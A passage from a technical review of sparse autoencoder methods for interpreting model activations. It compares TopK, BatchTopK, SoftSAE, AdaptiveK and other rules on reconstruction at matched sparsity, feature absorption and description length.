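| CLIP | 180 | 195.7 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
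| CLIP | 220 | 235.2 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| CLIP | 260 | 274.3 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Gemma | 20 | 19.5 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Gemma | 40 | 38.3 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Gemma | 80 | 75.6 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Gemma | 160 | 150.6 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Gemma | 320 | 302.3 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

In two rows, CLIP at 260 and Gemma at 20, BatchTopK's mean L0 falls outside the range of the TopK dictionaries. The corrected gains for these rows come from interpolating BatchTopK's results to TopK's count instead. The published FVE values have three decimal places, so rounding alone could change any of these gains by up to 0.001.

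The correction removes much of BatchTopK's apparent advantage on CLIP, but on Gemma it reveals an advantage that is mostly missing from the uncorrected figures. At a target of 80 on Gemma, both rules explain 0.882 of the variance, but BatchTopK uses 75.6 latents on average and TopK uses 80. At targets of 40 and 160, BatchTopK also explains the same fraction of the variance as TopK with 4 to 6 percent fewer latents.

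After the linear correction, the gain is between 0.002 and 0.004 on both models. At a target of 80 on Gemma, that is about 2 percent less unexplained variance. This small gain is consistent with the near-identical curves in the test-time experiment and the equal errors in *Mind the Tail*. Savings on BOS cannot explain the CLIP results, because each image has a single embedding and no BOS token. But the CLIP results may be weak evidence about language models. CLIP embeddings contain only 512 numbers, so a dictionary with 260 active latents is hardly sparse.

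### Absorption and other measures

A rule could give slightly better reconstruction and still produce less useful latents. Stępień and colleagues measured feature absorption on the Gemma dictionaries with the test from Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark. The test checks whether more specific latents take over from the latents for a word's first letter, and lower scores are better.

| Target | TopK | BatchTopK |
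|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.255 | 0.317 |
| 40 | 0.275 | 0.267 |
| 80 | 0.159 | 0.116 |
| 160 | 0.060 | 0.064 |
| 320 | 0.048 | 0.072 |

TopK scored better at three targets and BatchTopK at two, but correcting for mean L0 reverses one result. TopK's absorption score falls steeply between 80 and 160 latents, and linear interpolation gives about 0.072 at 150.6 latents, which is worse than BatchTopK's 0.064. The scores also appear noisy, since TopK's score rises from 0.255 to 0.275 between 20 and 40 latents before falling. These scores give no reason to prefer either rule.

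The benchmark also includes a spurious correlation removal test, which checks whether deleting a few latents can remove an unwanted association from a classifier. BatchTopK scored higher on this test at four of five targets. TopK scored higher at four of five targets on targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether deleting the latents for one concept leaves others intact. At a target of 320, TopK scored 0.174 on the perturbation test and BatchTopK scored 0.062.

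Both measures may be too unreliable to settle the question. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) compared one pair of dictionaries on both measures and reached opposite conclusions, depending on the measure, about whether dictionary size explained the difference in scores. They also cite an audit that checked both measures against known features and recommended using neither.

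### Seeds, tuning and learned directions

Baker and Li provide the best evidence on how much results vary between seeds. They trained each of their main configurations 13 times on a single-layer language model, using 2,048 latents and a target of 256 active. The standard deviation of FVE across seeds was only about 0.001, much smaller than the differences between their baselines.

| Rule | Mean L0 | FVE |
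|---|---|---|
| TopK | 256 | 0.900 |
| BatchTopK | 256 | 0.951 |
| JumpReLU | 269.5 | 0.921 |

BatchTopK leaves about half as much variance unexplained as TopK, by far the largest advantage in any of these comparisons. Chance differences between seeds cannot explain it, but it may have little to do with sharing latents among tokens. BatchTopK may instead have trained more of its dictionary, since about three quarters of the latents in the TopK dictionaries fired less than a tenth as often as they would if all latents were equally active. As with CLIP, the setting is also barely sparse, with 256 active latents for vectors of 512 numbers.

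The JumpReLU results again show that the rules differ in more than how much the number of active latents varies. JumpReLU had more active latents than BatchTopK, but its fraction of variance explained was 0.03 lower, a larger gap than the 0.02 between JumpReLU and TopK.

If the seed-to-seed variation in the *SoftSAE* dictionaries is similar, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.0014, so a gain of 0.002 or 0.003 in one row could easily be chance. With linear interpolation, though, BatchTopK does better in all eleven rows, which would rarely happen by chance alone.

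A training setting that consistently favored one rule could produce the same pattern. Stępień and colleagues chose their settings through an extensive automated search, but they list one set of values for each model, not for each rule. In Baker and Li's experiments, two configurations that differed only in how training adjusted the decoder's gradient and drew the initial weights had FVEs of 0.828 and 0.846. That gap is several times larger than the corrected gains from BatchTopK. But those dictionaries had an added penalty on the size of activations, and without it the gradient adjustment made no detectable difference.

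More seeds and better tuning would establish whether BatchTopK reliably beats TopK, but not why. Because the dictionaries are trained separately, a reliable gain could come from better directions, fewer dead latents or a better division of latents among tokens. Gao and colleagues' test-time experiment isolates the effect of that division for dictionaries trained with TopK, Multi-TopK or ReLU. Running the same test on a BatchTopK dictionary, with every token made to use $k$ latents, would help explain its advantage. If its error stayed the same, the gain over TopK would come from what the dictionary learned in training. If its error rose to TopK's level, the gain would probably come from letting the count vary.

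## Dictionaries that predict how many latents a token needs

One possible reason BatchTopK improves only slightly on TopK is that its threshold varies the number of active latents for reasons that have little to do with how many a token needs. Stępień and colleagues call this variation "largely incidental rather than a principled adaptation to input complexity". They argue that several high activations on one token may come from redundant latents or noise, so the number above the threshold needn't match the number of concepts present. They instead use a small network to predict from the activation vector how many latents to use.

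A fixed threshold activates too many latents on very long vectors and on inputs that match several similar latents, because it compares each activation with the same number regardless of what else is active. The case for prediction is strongest on these inputs, since a network that takes in the whole vector could learn to lower the count.

With thresholds, though, the number of active latents still varies with the input, because each latent has its own on-or-off decision based on the evidence for it. If all the latents' directions are orthogonal, these decisions already divide the latents among tokens as well as possible, so a predictor can't improve the division.

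Predicting the count also doesn't remove redundancy. In the earlier example with the vector $(5, 0, 2)$, the scores were 5, 4 and 2, and the best pair was the first latent and the third. With a predicted count of 2, the dictionary keeps the first and second latents, and with a count of 3 it keeps all three. No count gives the best pair, because the dictionary always keeps the latents with the highest scores.

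Like TopK, predicting a count sets a threshold that changes from token to token. A good enough predictor could reproduce a single global threshold by outputting the number of latents above it, or reproduce TopK by always outputting $k$. A dictionary that uses predicted counts should therefore reconstruct at least as well as either method, if training finds a good predictor.

### Predicting the count from text complexity

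*AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) bases the number of active latents on a text's complexity, as rated by another language model. GPT-4.1-mini scores each text from 0 to 10 on vocabulary, syntax, density of concepts, specialized knowledge, logical structure and reliance on outside context. The overall score is a weighted average, in which density of concepts has the largest weight, 25 percent. Yao, Zhang and Du then train a linear probe to predict this score from the activation vector of the text's last token.

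On Pythia-70M, the probe's predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.72 with the scores. A small neural network reached 0.74, so a linear probe captures most of what is available. The typical error was 1.4 points on the ten-point scale. For a predicted score $c$, the default settings give

$$k(c) = 20 + \frac{300}{1 + e^{-6(c/10 - 0.5)}}$$

Scores of 0, 5 and 10 produce counts of 34, 170 and 306. The dictionary then keeps the $k(c)$ largest activations.

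The formula cannot give a count above the listed maximum of 320, but one of the paper's main illustrations shows counts from 103 to 394 on Pythia-160M. With the same settings, counts on Gemma-2-2B stayed within this limit, ranging from 96 to 291. A maximum of 480 would yield 103 and 394 at predicted scores of about 2.5 and 7.5. Yao and colleagues also trained dictionaries with maximums of 480 and 640, so the illustration may come from a run with different settings.

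They also plot the count against complexity and find that it rises almost linearly. The formula makes the count rise with the predicted score, so the plot is not evidence that complex texts need more latents. For one physics text, the formula gave a count of 298 latents, but only 242 became active, presumably because the rest had no positive pre-activation.

Better reconstruction at equal mean L0 would be evidence that predicting the number of latents helps. Yao and colleagues trained AdaptiveK and seven other kinds of dictionary on eight language models, and AdaptiveK had the lowest error at comparable sparsity. But they trained on only the last token of each of 250,000 texts. That is about 122 updates with batches of 2,048, so the result may reflect which method learns fastest at the start. The dictionaries in Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark trained on 2,000 times as many vectors. AdaptiveK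 also differs from TopK in more than how it sets the number of active latents, because it adds an L1 penalty and a final phase that trains the probe and dictionary together.

Varying the sigmoid's steepness gives a better idea of what the complexity score contributes, because a steeper sigmoid makes the count depend more strongly on the score. Steepness also changes the mean count, which itself affects reconstruction. The last column below estimates the effect of the mean count from the run with a maximum of 480, which had a mean count of 313 and explained 0.768 of the variance.

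| Steepness | Range of counts | Mean count | FVE | FVE expected from the mean count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143–225 | 188 | 0.738 | 0.736 |
| 4 | 118–267 | 203 | 0.741 | 0.740 |
| 6 (default) | 96–291 | 214 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 8 | 80–304 | 222 | 0.743 | 0.745 |
| 12 | 58–315 | 232 | 0.742 | 0.748 |

As the range widens, the FVE goes from slightly above the estimate to slightly below it. The differences are only a few thousandths, and another comparison in the paper reports an FVE of 0.80 for what appear to be the default settings, so the trend could be noise. But there is no evidence here that following the complexity score more closely improves reconstruction.

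An appendix applies AdaptiveK to individual tokens in Gemma-2-9B.

| Token position | Predicted count | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 267 | 0.787 |
| 100 | 282 | 0.826 |
| 200 | 285 | 0.827 |
| 500 | 285 | 0.820 |
| 800 | 286 | 0.833 |
| 1,000 | 290 | 0.815 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the method works at any position. Reconstruction is fairly stable across positions, but the predicted count rises by less than 9 percent from the tenth token to the thousandth, and even at the tenth token it corresponds to a complexity score of roughly 7.6. Because the GPT-4.1-mini scores describe whole texts, the probe isn't trained to distinguish a comma from a technical term in the same sentence, and averages by position cannot show whether it does.

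### Learning the count from reconstruction error

SoftSAE, from Stępień and colleagues, predicts the number of latents without complexity scores. A network with one hidden layer maps the activation vector $x$ to a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying this number by twice the target $k$ gives the predicted count $\hat{k}$, so a token can receive at most $2k$ latents. The highest counts in Bussmann and colleagues' BatchTopK dictionary were more than twice the mean, so this cap would have excluded them.

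Ordinary top-k selection switches latents on and off abruptly, so it gives the predictor no useful gradient. During most of training, SoftSAE instead gives every latent a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to $\hat{k}$. The count can then change smoothly, and training raises it on tokens where extra latents reduce the error enough. A penalty on the mean predicted count stops it from rising everywhere:

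$$S = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\beta(\text{mean }\hat{k} - k)}\right)$$

With $\beta = 5$, the penalty is about 0.001 if the mean is one latent below the target, 0.14 at the target and 1.0 if it is one latent above. Because the penalty depends only on the mean, activating one more latent raises it by the same amount on every token. The best division of a latent budget across tokens requires this equal increase.

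With soft weights, the dictionary can store information in latents whose weights are tiny but not zero. To prevent this, Stępień and colleagues freeze the predictor near the end of training, round its output and switch to ordinary top-k selection.

The predictor learns from reconstruction error, so any relationship between its counts and visible complexity would be an empirical finding, whereas AdaptiveK builds one in by design. On CLIP embeddings of ImageNet images, the images with the lowest counts mostly showed single objects on plain backgrounds, and those with the highest counts mostly contained text or several objects. Many of the lowest-count images were of birds, which Stępień and colleagues attribute to CLIP representing birds in an easily separable way. A low count may therefore reflect both how simple the image is and how well the dictionary's directions suit its subject.

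They also took images with high counts and removed or simplified parts of them. Covering areas with black rectangles lowered the predicted count. Blurring, cropping and filling areas in to match the background lowered it more, perhaps because the sharp edges of a rectangle add information. These tests show that the predicted count changes with an image's content, but they don't show that the count is correct.

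They also do not show that a threshold would do worse. BatchTopK might also activate few latents on a bird against the sky and many on a crowded street with signs. Ranking the same images by their BatchTopK counts would directly test whether its variation is incidental.

SoftSAE's mean L0 differs from its target, so its reconstruction results need the same correction as BatchTopK's. The last column of the next table gives values interpolated linearly between TopK dictionaries.

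| Model | Target | SoftSAE's mean L0 | SoftSAE's FVE | TopK's FVE at that mean L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60 | 62.6 | 0.865 | 0.866 |
| CLIP | 100 | 104.2 | 0.906 | 0.907 |
| CLIP | 140 | 149.3 | 0.935 | 0.938 |
| CLIP | 180 | 187.2 | 0.954 | 0.958 |
| CLIP | 220 | 223.5 | 0.968 | 0.971 |
| Gemma | 40 | 36.7 | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Gemma | 80 | 74.4 | 0.874 | 0.878 |
| Gemma | 160 | 152.7 | 0.891 | 0.902 |
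| Gemma | 320 | 302.4 | 0.920 | 0.924 |

TopK does better in every row, though the first two gaps could be rounding. In the other two settings, CLIP at 260 and Gemma at 20, SoftSAE's mean L0 falls outside TopK's range, so the comparison requires interpolating SoftSAE's results instead, which puts it about 0.004 behind TopK in both. The paper's text describes SoftSAE as slightly better than BatchTopK on CLIP, but in its published figures SoftSAE is 0.002 to 0.006 worse at equal mean L0.

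A predictor that always output $k$ would turn SoftSAE into TopK, so the freedom to vary the count cannot explain the shortfall. Something in training must hurt SoftSAE more than varying the count helps it. One possible cause is the soft selection, since on Gemma only the last 10,000 of about 146,000 training steps used the ordinary top-k rule that the finished dictionary uses.

Compared with BatchTopK, SoftSAE does better on the quality of its latents than on reconstruction. The table shows at how many of the five Gemma targets SoftSAE had the better score. Matryoshka is the nested form of BatchTopK. Splitting measures how many latents share one concept, and the last two rows are the concept-removal tests from Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark.

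| Measure | Better than BatchTopK | Better than Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Feature absorption | 5 | 1 |
| Feature splitting | 3, with one tie | 2 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 4 | 0 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 3, with one tie | 1 |

SoftSAE's most consistent advantage is over BatchTopK on absorption, where lower scores are better. At a target of 40, for example, SoftSAE scored 0.226 and BatchTopK 0.267, while Matryoshka scored 0.056. SoftSAE did better than Matryoshka on absorption only at a target of 320, where it scored 0.029 and Matryoshka 0.110. At that target, SoftSAE also did better than Matryoshka on targeted probe perturbation, with 0.250 against 0.178, although that test may be unreliable.

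The lower absorption may come from soft selection rather than the predicted count. Soft selection gives a training signal to latents that an ordinary top-k rule would switch off, which could change the directions the dictionary learns. Training with soft selection but a constant count would separate the two effects.

The extra components also make training slower. On the same GPU, SoftSAE took about 6 hours to train on Gemma, while the other dictionaries took 2.5. On CLIP, it took 2 hours and the others took 1.5. Soft selection accounts for most of the extra time and becomes a bottleneck for dictionaries of around 65,000 latents.

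### Thresholds computed for each input

The number of active latents can also depend on the whole input without a trained predictor. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a function called sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero. It chooses $\tau$ so that the remaining activations sum to 1. For scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, $\tau$ is 0.45 and two latents stay active. If the first score rises to 2.0, $\tau$ becomes 1.0 and only that latent stays active. More latents are therefore active when several have similarly high scores than when one scores far above the rest.

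This rule needs neither a target count nor a sparsity penalty, but the number of active latents still depends on the activation vector's length. If the vector becomes ten times longer, the scores 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 become 10, 9 and 2, and only one latent stays active instead of two. Long vectors therefore tend to get fewer latents under sparsemax, whereas they get more under BatchTopK.

On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 3,072 latents, the sparsemax dictionary had a normalized error of 0.005 on web text, compared with 0.014 for TopK and BatchTopK. Wang and colleagues fixed TopK and BatchTopK at $k = 32$ without matching mean L0, so sparsemax may have used more latents. The TopK results also look unreliable, because the error went from 0.014 to 0.059, then 0.010, then 0.055 as the dictionary doubled three times, from 3,072 to 24,576 latents.

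The image experiments match sparsity more closely. The sparsemax dictionary averaged 24 active latents on ImageNet, so Wang and colleagues retrained TopK and BatchTopK with $k = 24$. When they classified food photographs from the full reconstructions, accuracy was 80.0 percent with sparsemax, 75.6 with BatchTopK and 47.7 with TopK. However, the sparsemax dictionary also derives its encoder and decoder from one shared set of vectors, which may explain part of its lead. In a separate ImageNet test on a standard ReLU dictionary, replacing ReLU with sparsemax helped far more than sharing the vectors did. That test doesn't show how much either change would improve BatchTopK.

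Top-AFA matches the length of the code to the length of the input. It relies on a theorem in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* that bounds how far the two lengths can differ for a dictionary of $h$ latents whose directions overlap by at most $\varepsilon$. The upper bound holds only if $\varepsilon(h-1) < 1$, which forces the directions to be linearly independent. This is impossible when a dictionary has more latents than dimensions. Length also doesn't reliably indicate the number of features, since a single feature of strength 10 produces a vector of the same length as 100 perpendicular features of strength 1.

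### Tests with known counts

The results for AdaptiveK, SoftSAE and sparsemax all come from the teams that introduced them and use real activations, where nobody knows how many features a vector contains. In synthetic data, that number is known. A good test would vary the number of features from one input to the next, independently of the vector's length, and compare each predicted count with the true one. It should include a JumpReLU or BatchTopK dictionary to see whether predicting the count works better than using a threshold. *SynthSAEBench* and the toy models in *Sparse but Wrong* could provide the data, since both record which features are active on each input.

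Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) come close to this test in *Projecting Assumptions*. They generated five clusters of points in a 128-dimensional space. The points in each cluster vary in 6, 14, 30, 62 or 126 dimensions, so a dictionary should use more latents on the clusters that vary in more dimensions. The clusters have similar total variance, so longer vectors cannot account for higher counts.

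TopK used the same number of latents on every cluster, and its error was higher on clusters with more dimensions. It explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents on the higher-dimensional clusters, though neither predicts a count. SpaDE applies sparsemax to the distances between an input and a set of learned reference points. At one setting, the number of latents it used matched the clusters' true dimensions almost exactly.

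This result is the best evidence that variation in the number of active latents under a threshold is more than incidental. It is more impressive because the clusters have equal total variance, so each direction in the 126-dimensional cluster carries only about a twenty-first as much variance as one in the 6-dimensional cluster. But each point belongs to only one cluster, and all points in a cluster have the same dimension, whereas a token in running text combines many features, and their number can change from one word to the next.

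Lu and colleagues tested a different approach, VAEase, on data with known dimensions. VAEase is a variational autoencoder, so its encoder outputs a mean and a noise level for each latent. It multiplies each latent by one minus its noise level, so a latent with the maximum noise level of 1 drops out on that input. Lu and colleagues prove that, as the decoder's assumed noise approaches zero, the number of latents the best solutions use on an input exactly equals the dimension of the surface the input lies on. Training may not reach these solutions.

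In their harder experiment, the data lay on four curved surfaces in a 100-dimensional space.

| Method | Surface 1 | Surface 2 | Surface 3 | Surface 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True dimension | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| VAEase | 5 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| TopK | 10 | 12 | 18 | 19 |
| L1 penalty | 20 | 26 | 39 | 29 |

VAEase came much closer than the others, but Lu and colleagues averaged the activations or noise levels over each surface before deciding which latents were active, so these figures aren't per-input counts. TopK had $k = 10$, so its 19 on the last surface means that different points used different sets of latents. The result shows that VAEase uses a consistent set of latents for each surface, but not whether TopK's failure comes from the fixed count or from inconsistent choices. All methods in this experiment also had multi-layer decoders, whereas a sparse dictionary adds up fixed directions.

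VAEase also did well on activations from a Pythia model, where it had a lower error than TopK (39.5 versus 45.1) with fewer latents on average (22.5 versus 30). But the right number of latents for each token is unknown here, so these results cannot confirm that VAEase finds it.

Even a correct count wouldn't show that a dictionary has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, where about 20 features were active on each input. The dictionaries matched these numbers, with 3,200 latents and a target mean L0 of 20. When some features were more common than others, every method recovered only the most common ones, and TopK did best.

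A sparse code may not mean that the data contain sparse features. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) applied dictionaries to random vectors with no sparse structure but widely varying lengths. The number of nonzero activations didn't reliably distinguish these vectors from vectors that each combine a few features. A predicted count that appears to measure complexity could therefore be tracking something about vector length.

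A shuffling test on real activations could at least show whether the predictions are useful. A researcher would run a trained SoftSAE dictionary normally, then randomly reassign its predicted counts among the tokens. The mean L0 and the spread of counts would stay the same, so any rise in error would come from giving tokens the wrong number of latents. Repeating the test with the number of latents above a global threshold in place of the predicted count, scaled to the same mean, would show whether the predictor adds information that the activations don't already provide.

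## What else a fair comparison could hold equal

Matching mean L0 gives every active latent the same weight, whichever token it falls on. Gao and colleagues leaned toward this view when they wrote that the constraint should ideally apply to the expected count. Ayonrinde fixes the expected count in advance and lets training divide the total among tokens. On this view, it is fair for a variable-count dictionary to place latents where they help most, because the comparison is testing the benefit of that freedom.

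One argument against matching only mean L0 is that a reader may struggle to make sense of a token with 63 active latents, even if another token with one active latent brings the average down to 32. A dictionary could have a low error partly because it uses explanations nobody can follow.

How much this matters depends on how a reader's effort grows with the count. If each latent makes sense on its own, effort is proportional to the count and the mean captures it. If the reader must also check how every pair of latents interacts, 32 latents on every token means 496 pairs per token, while an even mix of 1 and 63 means 976.5 on average. In general, the average number of pairs is

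$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(k^2 - k + v\right)$$

where $k$ is mean L0 and $v$ is the variance of the per-token count. Two dictionaries with the same mean L0 are then equally costly only if the variances match too.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that an interpretable dictionary needs independent additivity, meaning that understanding several latents together should amount to understanding each one separately. Otherwise people would have to understand combinations of latents, and there are far too many of those for human working memory. A linear decoder meets the requirement for vectors because it adds up directions. The meanings people attach to latents may not add up as neatly, so the objection about long explanations still has some force.

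### Matching a different count

Suppose a variable-count dictionary uses 20 latents on 60 percent of tokens, 40 on 30 percent and 80 on the remaining 10 percent. The $k$ of a comparable fixed-count dictionary then depends heavily on which statistic the researcher matches.

| Statistic to match | $k$ for the fixed-count dictionary |
|---|---|
| Mean | 32 |
| Median | 20 |
| 95th percentile | 80 |

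The choice of what to hold equal could easily decide the result. In the Gemma dictionaries of Stępień and colleagues, increasing TopK's active latents per token from about 37 to about 74 raised its FVE by 0.026, several times BatchTopK's gain of 0.002 to 0.004 over TopK at equal mean L0.

Median L0 is a poor budget because it doesn't limit the number of active latents on almost half of the tokens. A dictionary that used one latent on 51 percent of tokens and 500 on the rest would have a median L0 of 1.

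Holding a high percentile or a cap equal protects the reader from very long explanations, but it inherently favors fixed counts. An extra latent never raises the lowest achievable error, so under a cap of 80, a dictionary can do no better than to use 80 latents on every token. The comparison doesn't reward a dictionary for using fewer on easy tokens.

A cap on active latents per token works better alongside the mean than in place of it. In the earlier example with two tokens and four latents, a cap of three still allows the best split, but a cap of two forces an even split and raises the total error from 4.5 to 5.5. Researchers could gradually lower the cap on a BatchTopK dictionary, readjusting its threshold to keep the mean constant, and see when its advantage disappears. If a cap of twice the mean barely increased the error, the objection about long explanations would matter little in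 practice.

A researcher could also match the mean at each position, treating BOS separately, by giving TopK as many latents at each position as the variable-count dictionary uses there on average. In the earlier JumpReLU example, TopK would use 20 latents per token over the first 64 positions and 36 afterwards. Any remaining advantage could not come from moving latents between those two ranges. But this removes part of what a variable count is supposed to offer, so it is more useful for locating a gain than as the main comparison.

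The total number of active latents per document is a more plausible measure of effort, at least for someone who reads the explanation of a whole text. With equal means over an evaluation set, one document can still have many more active latents than another of the same length. Equal totals for each document prevent this, while still allowing the number to vary between tokens within the document.

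The total counts repeats, though. Ten tokens with the same 32 active latents have 320 activations, and so do ten tokens with 32 active latents each and none in common. The reader has 32 latents to learn in the first case and 320 in the second. When latents stay active through a passage, the number of distinct latents per document may be a better measure of the reader's effort.

### Description length

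Ayonrinde and colleagues propose measuring explanations in bits. They imagine sending activation vectors to a friend. For each vector, the sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly, and the friend uses the decoder to rebuild the vector to within an agreed error. The description length is the number of bits this takes. The sender must also transmit the decoder, but only once, so with enough data the latents account for most of the total.

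If a dictionary has $D$ latents and each activation needs $B$ bits, the length per token is at most roughly

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

since $\log_2 D$ bits are enough to name one latent. For a public GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, a mean L0 of 65 and 7 bits per activation, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation vector at the same precision takes 5,376.

This also gives a way to reject the trivial dictionary with one latent for every possible input. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that a latent for every sequence of 128 GPT-2 tokens would need 13,993 bits. That figure multiplies the two terms in the brackets, 1,999 bits for the name and 7 for the activation, when they should be added to give 2,006. With this correction, the trivial dictionary still needs more bits than the ordinary one, but the gap is much smaller, and it now needs fewer bits than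 sending the raw vector. The formula leaves out the size of its decoder, which would be astronomically large. The comparison also favors the ordinary dictionary, since that dictionary explains only 93 percent of the variance and isn't penalized for the rest.

Fewer active latents don't always mean a shorter description. Suppose two independent features are each present on 10 percent of tokens. A dictionary with one latent for each has a mean L0 of 0.20 and needs 0.938 bits per token to record which latents are active. Adding a third latent for tokens with both features, and reserving the first two for tokens with only one, lowers mean L0 to 0.19 but lengthens the description to 0.954 bits. If the features instead occur together on 8 percent of tokens, adding the third latent shortens the description from 0.938 to 0.685 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues use this contrast to separate useful splitting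 of features from wasteful splitting.

They also tested the measure on handwritten digits, using BatchTopK dictionaries of different widths with the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with a high mean L0 learned small fragments of digits, while wide ones with a low mean L0 learned something close to whole digits. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

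Description length doesn't settle whether the number of active latents should vary between tokens. The formula is proportional to L0, so its average over tokens depends only on mean L0. Ayonrinde and colleagues' more exact version sums the entropy of each latent's activations, which depends on how often and how strongly the latent fires, but not on which other latents fire with it. A fixed-count and a variable-count dictionary with the same firing rates and activation strengths therefore have equally long descriptions under both versions.

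A code that names all of a token's active latents at once does depend on the spread. The calculation that follows is new and doesn't come from their paper. With 12,288 latents, the number of possible sets of 32 is $\binom{12288}{32}$, and naming one of them takes about 317 bits. If half the tokens have one active latent and half have 63, the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log_2\tbinom{12288}{1} + \log_2\tbinom{12288}{63}\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(13.6 + 565.6) \approx 290$$

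plus one bit to state which kind of token it is. The uneven code is cheaper to name, although its longest explanation is twice as long. It's cheaper because the order of the latents doesn't matter, so each additional one costs less. The first latent on a token costs 13.6 bits, the 32nd costs 8.6 and the 63rd costs 7.6.

The saving depends on an extreme spread, however. With more possible counts, it takes more bits to state which one applies.

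| Counts, all with a mean of 32 | Bits to name the latents | Bits to state the count | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 on every token | 317.0 | 0 | 317.0 |
| Half 1, half 63 | 289.6 | 1.0 | 290.6 |
| Spread evenly from 1 to 63 | 308.6 | 6.0 | 314.6 |
| Spread evenly from 22 to 42 | 316.2 | 4.4 | 320.6 |

Encoding activation strengths at 7 bits each adds 224 bits to every row. A real BatchTopK dictionary probably resembles the last two rows more than the second, so its description length is nearly the same as TopK's at equal mean L0.

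Holding error equal instead of mean L0 makes more of a difference. On Gemma, BatchTopK needed an average of 75.6 latents per token to match the FVE that TopK reached with 80. With 16,384 latents and 7 bits per activation, BatchTopK uses about 1,220 bits per token and TopK about 1,285. Encoding the number of active latents for each token might add 8 bits to BatchTopK's total, which would leave its description about 4 percent shorter. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that description length can't be used to choose L0 at a given width, because the comparison requires every candidate to reconstruct about equally well. This is a limitation when tuning one dictionary, but not when comparing two rules at the same width and error.

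### Whether lower error is the right target

A more radical objection is that the sparsity–fidelity frontier is the wrong thing to optimize, whatever budget it uses. Gao and colleagues described the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with perfect reconstruction at $k = 1$. They also consider it unfair to compare reconstruction error between dictionaries of different widths. In their experiments, raising $k$ had mixed effects on other measures of quality. It made latents harder to explain with simple token patterns, but made it easier to find single latents for known concepts and gave latents more selective effects on the model's output. These trends broke down as $k$ approached the length of the activation vector.

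The $k = 1$ example has limited bearing on TopK and BatchTopK, since researchers normally compare them at the same width. *Sparse but Wrong* raises an objection that applies even at equal width. It uses artificial data with 50 orthogonal features, of which 11 are active on average. A dictionary with exactly the right directions, restricted to a mean L0 of 5, had a squared error of 4.88. A dictionary trained at that L0 had an error of 2.73, even though its latents were mixtures of several features. A frontier plot would therefore rank the trained dictionary higher.

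A case with two features and one permitted latent shows why. Suppose the first feature occurs alone on 40 percent of inputs, both occur on another 40 percent, and neither occurs on the rest. A latent for the first feature alone misses the second whenever both are present, so the average error is 0.4. Tilting the latent toward the second feature makes it slightly wrong when the first occurs alone but much better when both occur. With the first and second features mixed in a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4, the average error falls to 0.154.

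The paper warns about a mean L0 below the true mean, but its more general theorem depends on how many features are active on each input. The theorem covers a TopK dictionary with the correct directions, no bias terms, and the same weights in the encoder and decoder. If any input has more than $K$ active features, changing the directions slightly so that they mix features lowers the average error. This can happen even when $K$ equals the true mean. For example, if five independent features are each active on 40 percent of inputs, the mean is 2, but 32 percent of inputs have three or more active features. TopK with $K = 2$ has to drop at least one feature on each of those inputs. A variable-count dictionary with the same mean could use as many latents as there are active features on each input.

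This is potentially a better argument for variable counts than a small gain in reconstruction, because it concerns whether the latents are right, but it needs testing. The theorem implies positive mixing whenever one active feature is kept and another is left out. In the paper's own experiments, however, latents mixed negatively when features tended not to occur together, and didn't mix when features were uncorrelated. The paper attributes the negative mixing to the sign of an average product of feature strengths, but both strengths are positive in the case the proof covers, so their product can't be negative. Bias terms may explain the discrepancy, since a trained dictionary can use them to supply the average contribution of a feature it leaves out.

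The experiments also used BatchTopK and JumpReLU. According to the paper, the results should carry over to TopK, but this wasn't tested. Training TopK at the true mean L0 on the same artificial data would take little compute. If TopK mixed features that BatchTopK recovered, that would show a disadvantage of fixing the number of active latents per token that matching mean L0 hides.

For real models, *Sparse but Wrong* estimates the right L0 from how much the decoder's directions overlap, on the theory that mixing features makes them more similar. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the estimate is 200 to 250 for dictionaries with 32,768 latents, while most public dictionaries have a mean L0 below 100. Overlap rises sharply below the estimated range, and accuracy at identifying concepts from a few latents peaks near it.

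If the estimate is right, many comparisons use L0 values at which dictionaries may achieve lower error partly by mixing features. Stępień and colleagues used five L0 targets for Gemma at the same layer, and four were 160 or lower. However, their dictionaries were half as wide, and the right L0 should be lower for a narrower dictionary. The overlap curves can also be nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so they are better for ruling out a very low L0 than for picking an exact value.

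There may be no single right L0 for a dictionary. In a dictionary with a mean L0 of 750, some latents appeared cleaner than at 200, while others appeared more mixed. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that the same L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU's separate threshold for each latent could allow for this difference, but changing the mean L0 or the number of active latents per token can't.

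### Whether benchmarks can detect a difference

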